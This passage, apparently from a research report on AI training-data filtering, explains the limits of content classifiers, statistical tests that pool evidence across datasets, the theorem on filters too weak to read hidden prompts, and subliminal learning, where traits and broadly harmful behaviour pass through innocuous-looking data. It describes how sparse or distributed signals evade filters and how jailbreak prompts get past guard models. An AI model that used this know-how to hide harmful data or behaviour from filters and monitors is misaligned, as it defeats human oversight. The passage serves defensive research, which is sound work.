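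Accuracy on a labelled test doesn't perfectly predict how well a classifier works as a filter, though. Chen and colleagues measured their classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy scored 0.96, and a small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. The small classifier made a good filter on its own, but when the team combined it with the Claude classifier in a two-step filter, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data.

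The most likely explanation is the difference between real web pages and the labelled test documents, which language models had written in answer to exam questions. Labelling real documents might well solve this. But the team discovered the problem only by training a model on the filtered data and testing that model.

Better labels would fix many other misses and false alarms. A developer can train a guard model on more types of harm than ShieldGemma's four. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents safety classifiers for Polish, found that multilingual guard models wrongly flagged about one in six Polish prompts, while its own specialised classifiers had a low false positive rate. Disguised text is harder to catch. For one kind of disguise, the systems that Waibl and colleagues tested had a median detection rate of only 11.6%. The harm is still in the text, though, and a more capable model could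 learn to read it. Egler and colleagues built a language model auditor that worked out one code after viewing three training examples. A filter that receives only one example might not have enough text to do the same.

Other errors come from disagreement about the rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts controversial text as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. On the same prompts in one language, one version's F1 score was 84.8 out of 100 in strict mode and 40.5 in loose mode. More labels can teach a classifier what a provider considers unsafe, but the provider still has to decide that.

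Sometimes a classifier needs information from outside the item it is scoring. Anthropic found that its classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons wrongly flagged some discussions of current events. A later step reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified these discussions as harmless. Relabelling the conversations individually would not have supplied the context that came from reviewing them together.

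Training effects are the hardest for a content classifier to catch. Suppose a developer collected many files that had damaged models and many that had not, and labelled every example according to the file it came from. The best possible score for an example would then be the probability that a file containing it is harmful. For a sequence of numbers that is equally common in harmful and harmless files, that probability is the overall share of harmful files. More labels would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't help the developer tell harmful files from harmless ones.

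Developers can instead try to estimate each example's effect on the trained model directly, but Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that the resulting scores work inconsistently. An example that is slightly more common in harmful files than in harmless ones carries some evidence, but far too little to justify blocking it. A filter could use that evidence only by combining it with evidence from the other examples in the file.

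## How much evidence is lost by judging each example alone?

A provider can use standard statistics to calculate how many examples it must combine to detect a slight difference between harmful and harmless data. The same mathematics shows that combining scores has limits, some of which apply however large the dataset is.

### From one score to thousands

Suppose a filter gives each example a score. In harmless datasets, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In harmful datasets, the curve is the same but shifted up by 0.1, so the two overlap almost completely. A score of 2 is higher than about 98% of harmless scores, but it is only 1.2 times as likely in a harmful dataset as in a harmless one.

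A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless examples and about 1.3% of the examples in harmful datasets. The AUROC is 0.53. A different rule for single scores wouldn't help much. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012), a paper on hidden radio messages, uses a standard formula for the best possible test. The test's false positive rate and miss rate add up to 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. Here the distance is 0.04, so no test of a single score can have a detection rate more than 4 percentage points above its false positive rate.

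If the provider averages the scores of a whole dataset, the difference between the means is still 0.1, but the standard deviation of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. For 1,000 independent scores, it is 0.032, so a difference of 0.1 is more than three standard deviations.

| Scores averaged | AUROC | Detection at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
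| 100 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 80% |
| 2,500 | 0.9998 | 99.6% |

Averaging scores also works better than counting flags. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, a threshold of 2.33 would flag about 10 examples if the dataset is harmless and 13 if it is harmful. To reject no more than 1% of harmless datasets, the provider would have to allow up to 18 flags, and the tally would catch only about 7% of harmful datasets. A threshold of 0 would flag half of harmless examples, which makes it useless for blocking individual examples, but counting those flags would catch about 56% of harmful datasets. A provider that keeps a tally should therefore use a much lower threshold for counting than for blocking.

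These figures assume that the provider already knows which score to average. If it has to search among 100 candidate scores, it can lower the false positive rate of each test to 0.01%, which keeps the total at or below 1%. If one of the 100 has the difference of 0.1, catching 80% of harmful datasets takes only about 2,100 examples, compared with 1,000 when the provider knows the score.

### How quickly evidence adds up

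Relative entropy measures how much evidence an average example provides. If p₁(x) is the probability (or density) of a score x in harmful datasets and p₀(x) is its probability in harmless ones, then

D = the average of ln( p₁(x) / p₀(x) ) over examples from harmful datasets

For the two bell curves, the log ratio inside the average is 0.1x − 0.005. Its average is 0.005 in harmful datasets, where the mean of x is 0.1, and −0.005 in harmless ones, where the mean is 0, so D is 0.005.

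The probabilities of independent examples multiply, so their log ratios add. A thousand examples therefore have a relative entropy of 5, a thousand times that of one example. If the provider holds the false positive rate fixed and keeps adding examples, the miss rate of the best test eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by D.

The provider doesn't have to choose the number of examples in advance. A sequential test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, adds each example's log ratio to a running total and flags the source when the total reaches ln(1/α), where α is the false positive rate. For a rate of 1%, that threshold is ln(100), or about 4.6. At this point the scores are 100 times as probable under the harmful distribution as under the harmless one, and a harmless source has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching the threshold.

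The total from a harmful source rises by D per example on average, so the test needs about ln(1/α)/D examples, which here is 4.6/0.005, or about 920. The number varies from one harmful source to another, with a standard deviation of about 600. A test with a fixed number of examples would need about 2,200 to catch 99% of harmful datasets at the same false positive rate.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applies this formula to groups of accounts on a chat service. Khilar concludes that attackers who imitate ordinary users more closely delay detection but don't prevent it, as long as some difference remains. The delay can be long. For the bell curves, D is half the square of the difference between the means, so halving the difference to 0.05 quadruples the number of examples needed, to about 3,700.

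Waiting also works only if more examples are coming. An active account keeps sending prompts, but a fine-tuning file has a fixed length. If a file contains 200 examples, averaging their scores catches about 18% of harmful files at a 1% false positive rate, and the provider can't get more evidence from those scores.

### Harmless datasets differ from one another

So far, every harmless dataset has had the same underlying mean, but real ones differ. A file of legal questions and a file of recipes could easily have different average scores for reasons unrelated to harm.

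Suppose the underlying means of harmless files vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and those of harmful files vary just as much around 0.1. With a million examples, the provider can measure a file's mean almost perfectly, but it can't tell whether a mean of 0.1 comes from harmful content or from the file's subject. At a 1% false positive rate, it can detect at most about 9% of harmful files, however many examples each file contains.

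Probably the most important practical limit on averaging is that the examples in a file aren't independent evidence about whether the file is harmful, because they share a subject, a style and an author. Collecting more examples doesn't solve this, but a provider can reduce the problem by comparing each file with harmless files of the same kind, or by finding a score that varies less between harmless files.

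### A few harmful examples in a large dataset

Averaging also works badly when most of the dataset is harmless. If only 1% of the examples come from the harmful distribution, the mean of the whole dataset is 0.001 instead of 0.1. With 10,000 examples, the average detects 1.3% of such datasets, which is no better than a single score in the original example. Detecting 80% of them takes about 10 million examples, of which 100,000 are harmful.

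A better test wouldn't help much. The relative entropy of the mixture is about 0.0000005 per example, so even the sequential test would need roughly 9 million examples.

The reason is that evidence falls with the square of the harmful share. If a fraction ε of a dataset comes from the harmful distribution P₁ and the rest from the harmless distribution P₀, each example follows the mixture (1 − ε)P₀ + εP₁. The mixture makes some scores slightly more common and others slightly less common. These changes must cancel, because probabilities add up to 1, and so the terms proportional to ε cancel in the relative entropy too. For small ε, what remains is approximately

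D ≈ ε²C/2

where C is a constant that depends on how different P₁ and P₀ are. With m harmful examples among n, ε is m/n, and the evidence in the whole dataset is

nD ≈ m²C/(2n)

The risk of detection stays the same if the number of harmful examples, m, grows in proportion to the square root of the dataset's size, n. A dataset 100 times as large can therefore hold 10 times as many harmful examples at the same risk, and their share of the dataset falls to a tenth of what it was.

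This is the square-root law, which comes from research on steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking material such as photographs. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* noted that detectors conventionally judged each object individually, and investigated pooling evidence from a large set instead. In a later talk, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010), Ker gave a short proof of the law for images made of independent pixels. If the number of altered pixels grows faster than the square root of the total number of pixels, a simple counting detector can get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy. If it grows more slowly, every possible detector eventually does little better than guessing.

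Bash and colleagues proved a similar law for radio. A sender who wants to stay hidden in background noise has to weaken the signal as the transmission gets longer, and the number of bits they can send is proportional to the square root of the transmission's length. Anyone who tries to send more will either be detected or send a message the receiver can't reliably decode.

For a provider, the law means that it matters a great deal which examples it pools. Here are the detection rates for the same 1,000 harmful examples in datasets of different sizes:

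| Examples in the dataset | Harmful share | Detection at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.3% |

If all 1,000 examples came from one customer or website, the provider should test that source separately, because mixing it with other data hides the signal.

The exponent can be higher than one half. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) cites an experiment on sets of up to 16,000 real images, in which the amount of data that could be hidden at constant risk grew roughly as n to the power 0.85. At that rate, a set 16 times as large can hold nearly 11 times as much hidden data, compared with 4 times under the square-root law. This is probably because hiding data in some images barely changes a detector's output. The sender in that experiment used the same detector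 as the inspector. When Dworetzky and Fridrich gave the two sides different detectors, the exponent generally fell, even if the sender had the better one. This gives providers a reason to keep the details of their detectors private.

### Higher Criticism

Rare harmful examples are easier to find if each one stands out more. Suppose again that 1% of a dataset is harmful, but that those examples score 2 higher on average instead of 0.1. A score of 2 or even 3 is still unremarkable in a large dataset, since about 13 of every 10,000 harmless examples score above 3. With 10,000 examples, three simple tests give these results:

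| Test | Detection at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 37% |
| Highest single score | 26% |
| Number of scores above 3 | 87% |

The average includes 9,900 harmless scores that add only noise, while the highest score leaves out nearly all the harmful ones. Counting the scores above 3 works better because a harmless dataset has about 13 of them and the mixed one has about 29. But the provider would have to know that 3 is a good cutoff, and the best cutoff depends on how rare and how strong the signal is.

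Higher Criticism is a method that tries all the cutoffs. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed it from an idea of the statistician John Tukey, who had introduced it to students in 1976 with a story. A young psychologist runs 250 tests, finds that 11 are significant at the 5% level, and is proud of the result until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising:

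HC = √n × (fraction significant at level a − a) / √( a(1 − a) )

For the psychologist, this is about −0.4. With 20 significant results, it would have been 2.2. Tukey suggested treating values of 2 or more as significant.

Donoho and Jin calculate this value at every level a up to some maximum and take the largest. For a content filter, each example gets a p-value, the probability that a harmless example would score at least as high, so a low a corresponds to a high cutoff. Trying so many cutoffs increases the chance of a false alarm, so the threshold for HC has to be higher, but in theory it rises only from about 2.1 for 10,000 examples to 2.3 for a million.

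They compare the method with the best possible test in a model where the harmful share of n examples is n^(−β) and the harmful scores are higher by √(2r ln n). There is a boundary value of r:

- r = β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

As n grows, every test fails below the boundary, while above it Higher Criticism detects the harmful examples with an error rate that falls to zero, without needing to know β or r. Among a million examples of which about 250 are harmful, the boundary corresponds to a difference in scores of about 1.7, while a test that uses only the highest score would need about 1.9. If fewer than about 32 are harmful, Higher Criticism and the highest-score test have the same boundary. These results hold for very large n, so they are only a rough guide for any particular dataset.

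The best cutoff is often well above the typical harmful score. For weaker signals, it is about twice the difference in means. A cutoff that high excludes most harmful examples, but it excludes an even larger share of harmless ones. In the example with 10,000 scores, counting those above 3 would catch 87% of datasets, compared with 79% for those above 2.

Higher Criticism can show that a dataset contains harmful examples, but not which ones they are. Of the 29 scores above 3, about 16 would come from harmful examples and 13 from harmless ones. The other 84 harmful examples would score lower, among thousands of harmless ones, so deleting every example that scores above 3 would leave most of the harmful ones in the dataset. The provider would have to reject the whole dataset or investigate it in some other way.

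The method also depends on accurate p-values. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that Higher Criticism assumes the distribution of harmless scores is known. A review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), describes tests by Arias-Castro and Wang that require only that this distribution be symmetric. Scores from real text may not even be symmetric. When Khilar tried Higher Criticism on real chat logs, it raised false alarms in 7.5% of weeks instead of the intended 1%.

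### When the distributions match

All of these tests work only if scores are distributed differently in harmful and harmless datasets. If the distributions are identical, D is zero, and any test of the scores has an AUROC of 0.5, however many examples it uses.

The square-root law also fails when a hiding method's output has the same distribution as ordinary material. Ker calls such a method perfect. The amount of hidden data can then grow in direct proportion to the material, with no added risk, but Ker questions whether anyone could know a real distribution well enough to match it, or be sure that they had. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, proved a version of the law for a broad class of noisy channels, provided that no mixture of the sender's signals looks exactly like an idle channel.

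A partial match is nearly as bad. Suppose 20% of harmless datasets have the same distribution as the harmful ones. Any test that flags half of the harmful datasets will also flag half of that 20%, so its false positive rate will be at least 10%. A test with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 5% of harmful datasets. Khilar proves the equivalent result for groups of accounts: the detection rate can't exceed α/π, where α is the false positive rate and π is the probability that a harmless group with the same behaviour is present.

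But a match on one feature doesn't imply a match on all of them. Consider files of yes-or-no answers. In harmless files, each answer is independently "yes" or "no" with equal probability. In harmful files, all the answers are the same, with "yes" throughout half of the files and "no" throughout the other half. A single answer carries no evidence, because "yes" has a probability of 50% in both kinds of file. Ten answers together are strong evidence, because a harmless file would give ten identical answers only about once in 512 times. The rule that evidence adds up doesn't apply here, because the answers in the harmful files aren't independent. All of the evidence is in how the answers relate to one another, so a filter that scores each answer alone would miss it.

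Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that fine-tuning data made up entirely of permitted, likely interactions can still carry disallowed information. They recommend more research on defences that examine many examples together. To work, such a defence will need to find a feature that differs between harmful and harmless datasets.

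### When the evidence takes too long to read

The bounds based on relative entropy assume that a test can make full use of the evidence. A real filter has limited computing time, and some evidence may take too long to extract. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some language model and some second source of prompts such that the second source's prompts make that model produce harmful output, but no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably distinguish them from the harmless ones.

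These prompts contain evidence of harm, since the model can find the harmful request, but the filter doesn't have enough time to find it.

The theorem mainly assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. Cryptographers have good candidates, but the best-known one depends on an unproven assumption. The theorem also assumes that the filter lets harmless prompts through and can't use the model's internal workings, although its developers may test the model as much as they like while building it. *Lecture 18* by Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, gives a formal version that also requires harmful requests to be a very small share of all possible requests.

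Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the proof uses a model that somebody built to respond to these prompts, so the theorem doesn't imply that an existing, honestly trained model has the same weakness. They also note that it doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. According to the notes, such a filter would be pointless, because the provider could use it in place of the model, and it would be just as hard to align. But a model that only classifies prompts might be easier to train and test than one that has to answer them.

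In practice, though, most filters are much weaker than the models they protect. Ball and colleagues point out that the largest version of Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. In their small experiments, an older version let through 34% of 1,097 published jailbreak prompts, and between 66% and 88% when they disguised the prompts in various simple ways. These experiments show that a weak filter can miss what a stronger model can read, but they don't test the theorem, which concerns prompts that no fast filter could read.

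A second theorem covers filters on a model's output, even filters that run for longer than the model. But it assumes a kind of harm that is too hard for the filter to recognise, such as a business plan whose damage becomes clear only after somebody carries it out. It has little bearing on plainly dangerous output, such as weapons instructions.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), acknowledges that the model in the main proof may behave in a contrived way, but argues that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it isn't evidence that today's models have this weakness.

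The theorem is most relevant to systems in which a filter that uses little compute decides which prompts reach one that uses more. It is less relevant to filters that use the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, because the proof covers only filters without that access. The formal version in the lecture notes limits a fast filter to slightly better than chance on a single prompt, but it doesn't rule out that this small advantage could add up when a very large number of prompts are pooled.

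## Can data with no visible trace of a trait pass it on?

In experiments, data with no visible trace of a trait can pass it on. A language model can acquire another model's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers that the other model wrote, even though the lists contain nothing about animals. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in 2026, and named it subliminal learning. It is the clearest known example of a training effect that nobody could find by reading the data. But it depends heavily on the details of training, and researchers disagree about how it works.

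### The number experiment

The experiment uses two copies of the same language model: a teacher, which writes training data, and a student, which trains on it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it in these steps:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling it that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
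2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the teacher's system prompt.
5. Ask the student 50 test questions, 100 times each, and count how often it names the animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, students of an owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. In one version of the experiment, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after it.

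Training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, so a fair test also needs a control student that trains on numbers from a teacher without the preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained such controls and found that they did not acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues tried teachers and students with independent starting points and found no transfer. That suggests the effect of the numbers depends on the model that trains on them, and that they don't contain a coded message about owls that would affect any model.

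Gisler and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues passed on broadly harmful behaviour in the same way as a favourite animal, even after removing numbers with negative associations. Egler and colleagues included one dataset of this kind among the attack datasets they ran through OpenAI's moderation service.

### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step towards a trait. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on other data, which may be unrelated to the trait. By the theorem, this step can't move the student away from the trait and will normally move it closer.

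The core of the argument is short. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each output on the unrelated data changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about JΔ. If the student measures its error by squared differences, gradient descent moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is then

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

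which is a square, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's step had no effect on the unrelated outputs. Because the teacher moved in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, any movement that overlaps with it also strengthens the trait.

Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The trait depends only on *a*, and the unrelated output is 0.01*a* + *b*. If the teacher raises *a* by 1, its unrelated output rises by 0.01. A student that imitates this output will mostly raise *b*, which affects the output 100 times as strongly as *a* does, but it will also very slightly raise *a*.

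The argument depends on the shared starting point because the same J appears twice. A student with different parameters has a different J, and the overlap could then be negative. The theorem also covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps still move towards the trait once the teacher is far from the starting point.

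*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studied a full training run, using a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on a digit, it recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

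About 78% of the student's steps pointed partly in the direction of better digit recognition, but the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small overlap from every step, the student imitated the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. In this network, at least, the overlap accounted for nearly all of what the student learned about digits.

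### Many small pushes

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account that doesn't require a shared starting point. It relies on a regularity that they call log-linearity. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r,

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ turns the system prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), and ψ does the same for the prompt and response together. The dot means to multiply matching entries and add the results. A good approximation needs vectors with roughly 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts.

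If this holds, a system prompt about owls corresponds to a direction, v = φ(owl prompt) − φ(no prompt). Each training example's overlap with that direction, v · ψ(p, r), is positive if the owl prompt makes the response more likely. For a list of numbers, it is usually very small. But Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, explain that fine-tuning moves a model in a direction that depends on the sum of all the examples' vectors. If enough small overlaps have the same sign, the model behaves as if it had the owl prompt.

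The overlaps tend to be positive because the teacher wrote the numbers with the owl prompt in place. Their average is the relative entropy between the teacher's responses with and without the prompt, so it can't be negative. A detector could therefore accumulate evidence by adding up the same small differences that change the student, if it had the teacher model and knew which system prompt to test for.

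As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each of 10,000 examples raises the log-odds of some behaviour by 0.0004 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across examples. (The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)).) Together, the examples raise the log-odds by an average of 4.0. The standard deviation of the total is only 0.5, because it grows with the square root of the number of examples. An increase of 4.0 would take a behaviour with a probability of 1% from log-odds of −4.6 to −0.6, which is a probability of about 36%.

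| Examples | Total change in log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.0004 ± 0.005 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 ± 0.16 | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 2.0 ± 0.35 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 36% |
| 20,000 | 8.0 ± 0.7 | 97% |

No single example stands out, because the average push toward the behaviour is less than a tenth of the noise. About 47% of the examples push the model away from the behaviour. Yet the combined push from 10,000 examples is eight standard deviations above zero.

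This argument simplifies real training, where the effect of an example depends on what the model has already learned. Log-linearity is an approximation, and the argument also assumes that fine-tuning barely changes ψ. The best evidence for the account is that it predicted something new. If ordinary data contains many weak overlaps with many behaviours, some subsets of it should have hidden effects even though no biased teacher wrote them. Aden-Ali and colleagues found such subsets in existing datasets of preferred and rejected answers. Models trained on them adopted preferences or a persona, or answered in a language that did not appear in the data.

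### Why it takes so many examples

In the illustration, training ten times on the same 1,000 examples also gives an average total of 4.0, but the noise is 1.6 instead of 0.5, because each repeated example repeats its own noise. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that, in real students, more unique examples strengthened the transfer, while extra passes over a small dataset did not have the same effect.

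Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether small datasets lack information about the trait or contain too much noise in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They gave the teacher a trait by adding a known vector to its internal activity, then measured how closely the student recovered that vector from number sequences. When the student trained on the numbers alone, recovery was far from complete even with tens of thousands of sequences. A few hundred sequences were enough for almost perfect recovery when the student could also learn from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. The small dataset therefore already contained the information, and the extra data mainly averaged out the randomness in sampling the teacher's numbers.

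Some developers train students on a teacher's probabilities. In one such method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities for each next token, so a filter that checks the text examines only the student's writing. Tang and colleagues transferred animal preferences this way, even though they screened the text for the animal and related words. A few hundred texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts. The transfer came partly from the teacher's probabilities for animal names. Leaving those names out of the training signal greatly reduced the transfer but didn't always eliminate it.

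### What carries the trait?

Researchers have tried to identify which parts of a list of numbers pass on a trait. Schrodi and colleagues compared what teacher models with different favourite animals would write if each always chose its most probable next token. According to Weckbecker and colleagues, the resulting datasets were nearly identical, differing only in scattered tokens, which Schrodi and colleagues called divergence tokens. When the student model received no training signal from these tokens, most of the effect disappeared.

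Weckbecker and colleagues found that divergence tokens made up about 10% of their data and were generally the best guide to which tokens mattered. Other tokens may matter too. For one model and animal, a different ranking method selected a tenth of the data, and this subset produced the full effect even though it included only 20% of the divergence tokens.

This doesn't help a per-item filter much, because a divergence token is an ordinary number in a list, and finding it requires a comparison with other teachers that have different preferences.

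Tang and colleagues found that the order of the numbers can matter little. They counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. This removed any pattern within a list, but in small Pythia models, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's own. In OLMo models, the figure was only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of chat models found that similar changes removed most of the effect. Where frequencies do carry the trait, the signal is visible only across the whole dataset, because a single short list can't show that a number is slightly too common.

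Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied the models' internal activity. A steering vector is a direction in that activity that pushes a model's behaviour towards some trait when it is added while the model runs. The researchers calculated the average difference that the animal prompt made to the teacher's activity and treated it as a steering vector. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference, even though the prompt was still there, but students did acquire it when the vector was added without the prompt.

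The students developed a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the new behaviour. This suggests an explanation. A vector for loving cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also has accidental effects on unrelated text, such as making certain numbers slightly more common. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the accidental effects. The easiest way for a student to reproduce those effects is to learn the vector, which also gives it the love of cats.

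The explanation also accounts for failures. Among 16 animals, those whose vectors strongly changed a model's stated favourite were usually the ones that transferred. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, neither the vector nor the training had this effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the parameters that teacher and student share made the transfer stronger, which further supports the idea that accidental connections carry the trait.

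Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain the whole effect. Tang and colleagues raise a more serious doubt. In their models, how well a vector worked predicted transfer, but not after they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

These explanations are mostly compatible. Divergence tokens concern where the signal is in the data, steering vectors concern what changes in the student, and log-linearity concerns why weak signals add up.

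### Text that contradicts the trait

Numbers are an unusual kind of training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. In a system prompt, they told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved a certain animal. They then asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects without changing their meaning. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal. They trained student models on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared them with students of a teacher that had no system prompt.

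Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison students did, and students of the eagle-loving teacher chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The differences for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the difference for owls was not statistically significant.

The team then had the same kind of teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted its favourite animal, including one that called dolphins vicious bullies. Students still moved towards dolphins by 18.1 points and towards eagles by 12.8. Exposure to text about dolphins doesn't explain this, because students of the neutral teacher, which paraphrased the same insults, chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, not significantly more than the untrained model's 31.8%. An accurate content classifier would have labelled the training data hostile to dolphins.

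The weak point is that the paraphrases may not have been faithful, since the biased teacher might have softened the insults a little. A second judge found softened or reversed sentiment in fewer than 0.5% of the accepted paraphrases, and the team's search for suspicious words found little. "Wave", for example, appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's. But no human panel checked the paraphrases, and Gisler and colleagues say they can't rule out subtle differences in meaning. The judge and the word search would also be likely to miss slight differences spread over 10,000 sentences.

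### A fragile effect

Most of these experiments use animal preferences, which are easy to measure but give little evidence of how often dangerous traits would transfer. The evidence for other traits is growing. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. The student could already count letters a little, so this shows only that unrelated data can strengthen an existing ability.

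The effect can also vanish after a small change in the system prompt. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time was using the system prompt from its training, which introduced it as Qwen. With no system prompt, it named wolves 12.9% of the time. Another student, trained with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, named wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% of the time with the Qwen prompt. This sensitivity makes subliminal learning less reliable, but it could also make the effect harder to notice, because a provider that tested the second student with the Qwen prompt would find nothing.

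The training method also matters. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The adapter's rank determines how many are added. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters, so they called the whole effect an artifact of LoRA.

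That claim now looks too strong. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all of its parameters trained. Training all of the parameters could also transfer the preference, but it took far more data. Penalties that keep a model close to its original parameters made the transfer stronger. Tang and colleagues also transferred a preference by training all of a model's parameters, though the model had only 160 million.

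Some apparent failures to pass on a trait may result from how the trait was measured. Feng and colleagues noticed that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when they wrote stories or answered everyday questions.

### Does it work between different models?

The theorem shows that a shared starting point is sufficient for subliminal learning, but not that it is necessary. If it were necessary, a provider could mostly avoid subliminal learning by never training a model on data from related models. Blank and colleagues did find that a steering vector from one model was little help in predicting another model's numbers, which would explain weak transfer between models.

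Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic test. They varied the models' random parameters before pretraining, the pretraining data and its order, and the models' size and architecture. They trained students under many settings and counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column gives the median increase in that probability among these students.

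| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial parameters and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
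| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates are higher than chance would explain. For pairs with different architectures, 774 students beat every control, while chance would produce more than 229 only 5% of the time. So none of the shared properties is necessary for transfer. But transfer between different models was usually weak, with occasional exceptions, such as a Pythia student that gained 61 points from a teacher with different initial parameters and a different data order. These models were small and had no chat training, so the figures may not apply to commercial models. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between larger models from different families.

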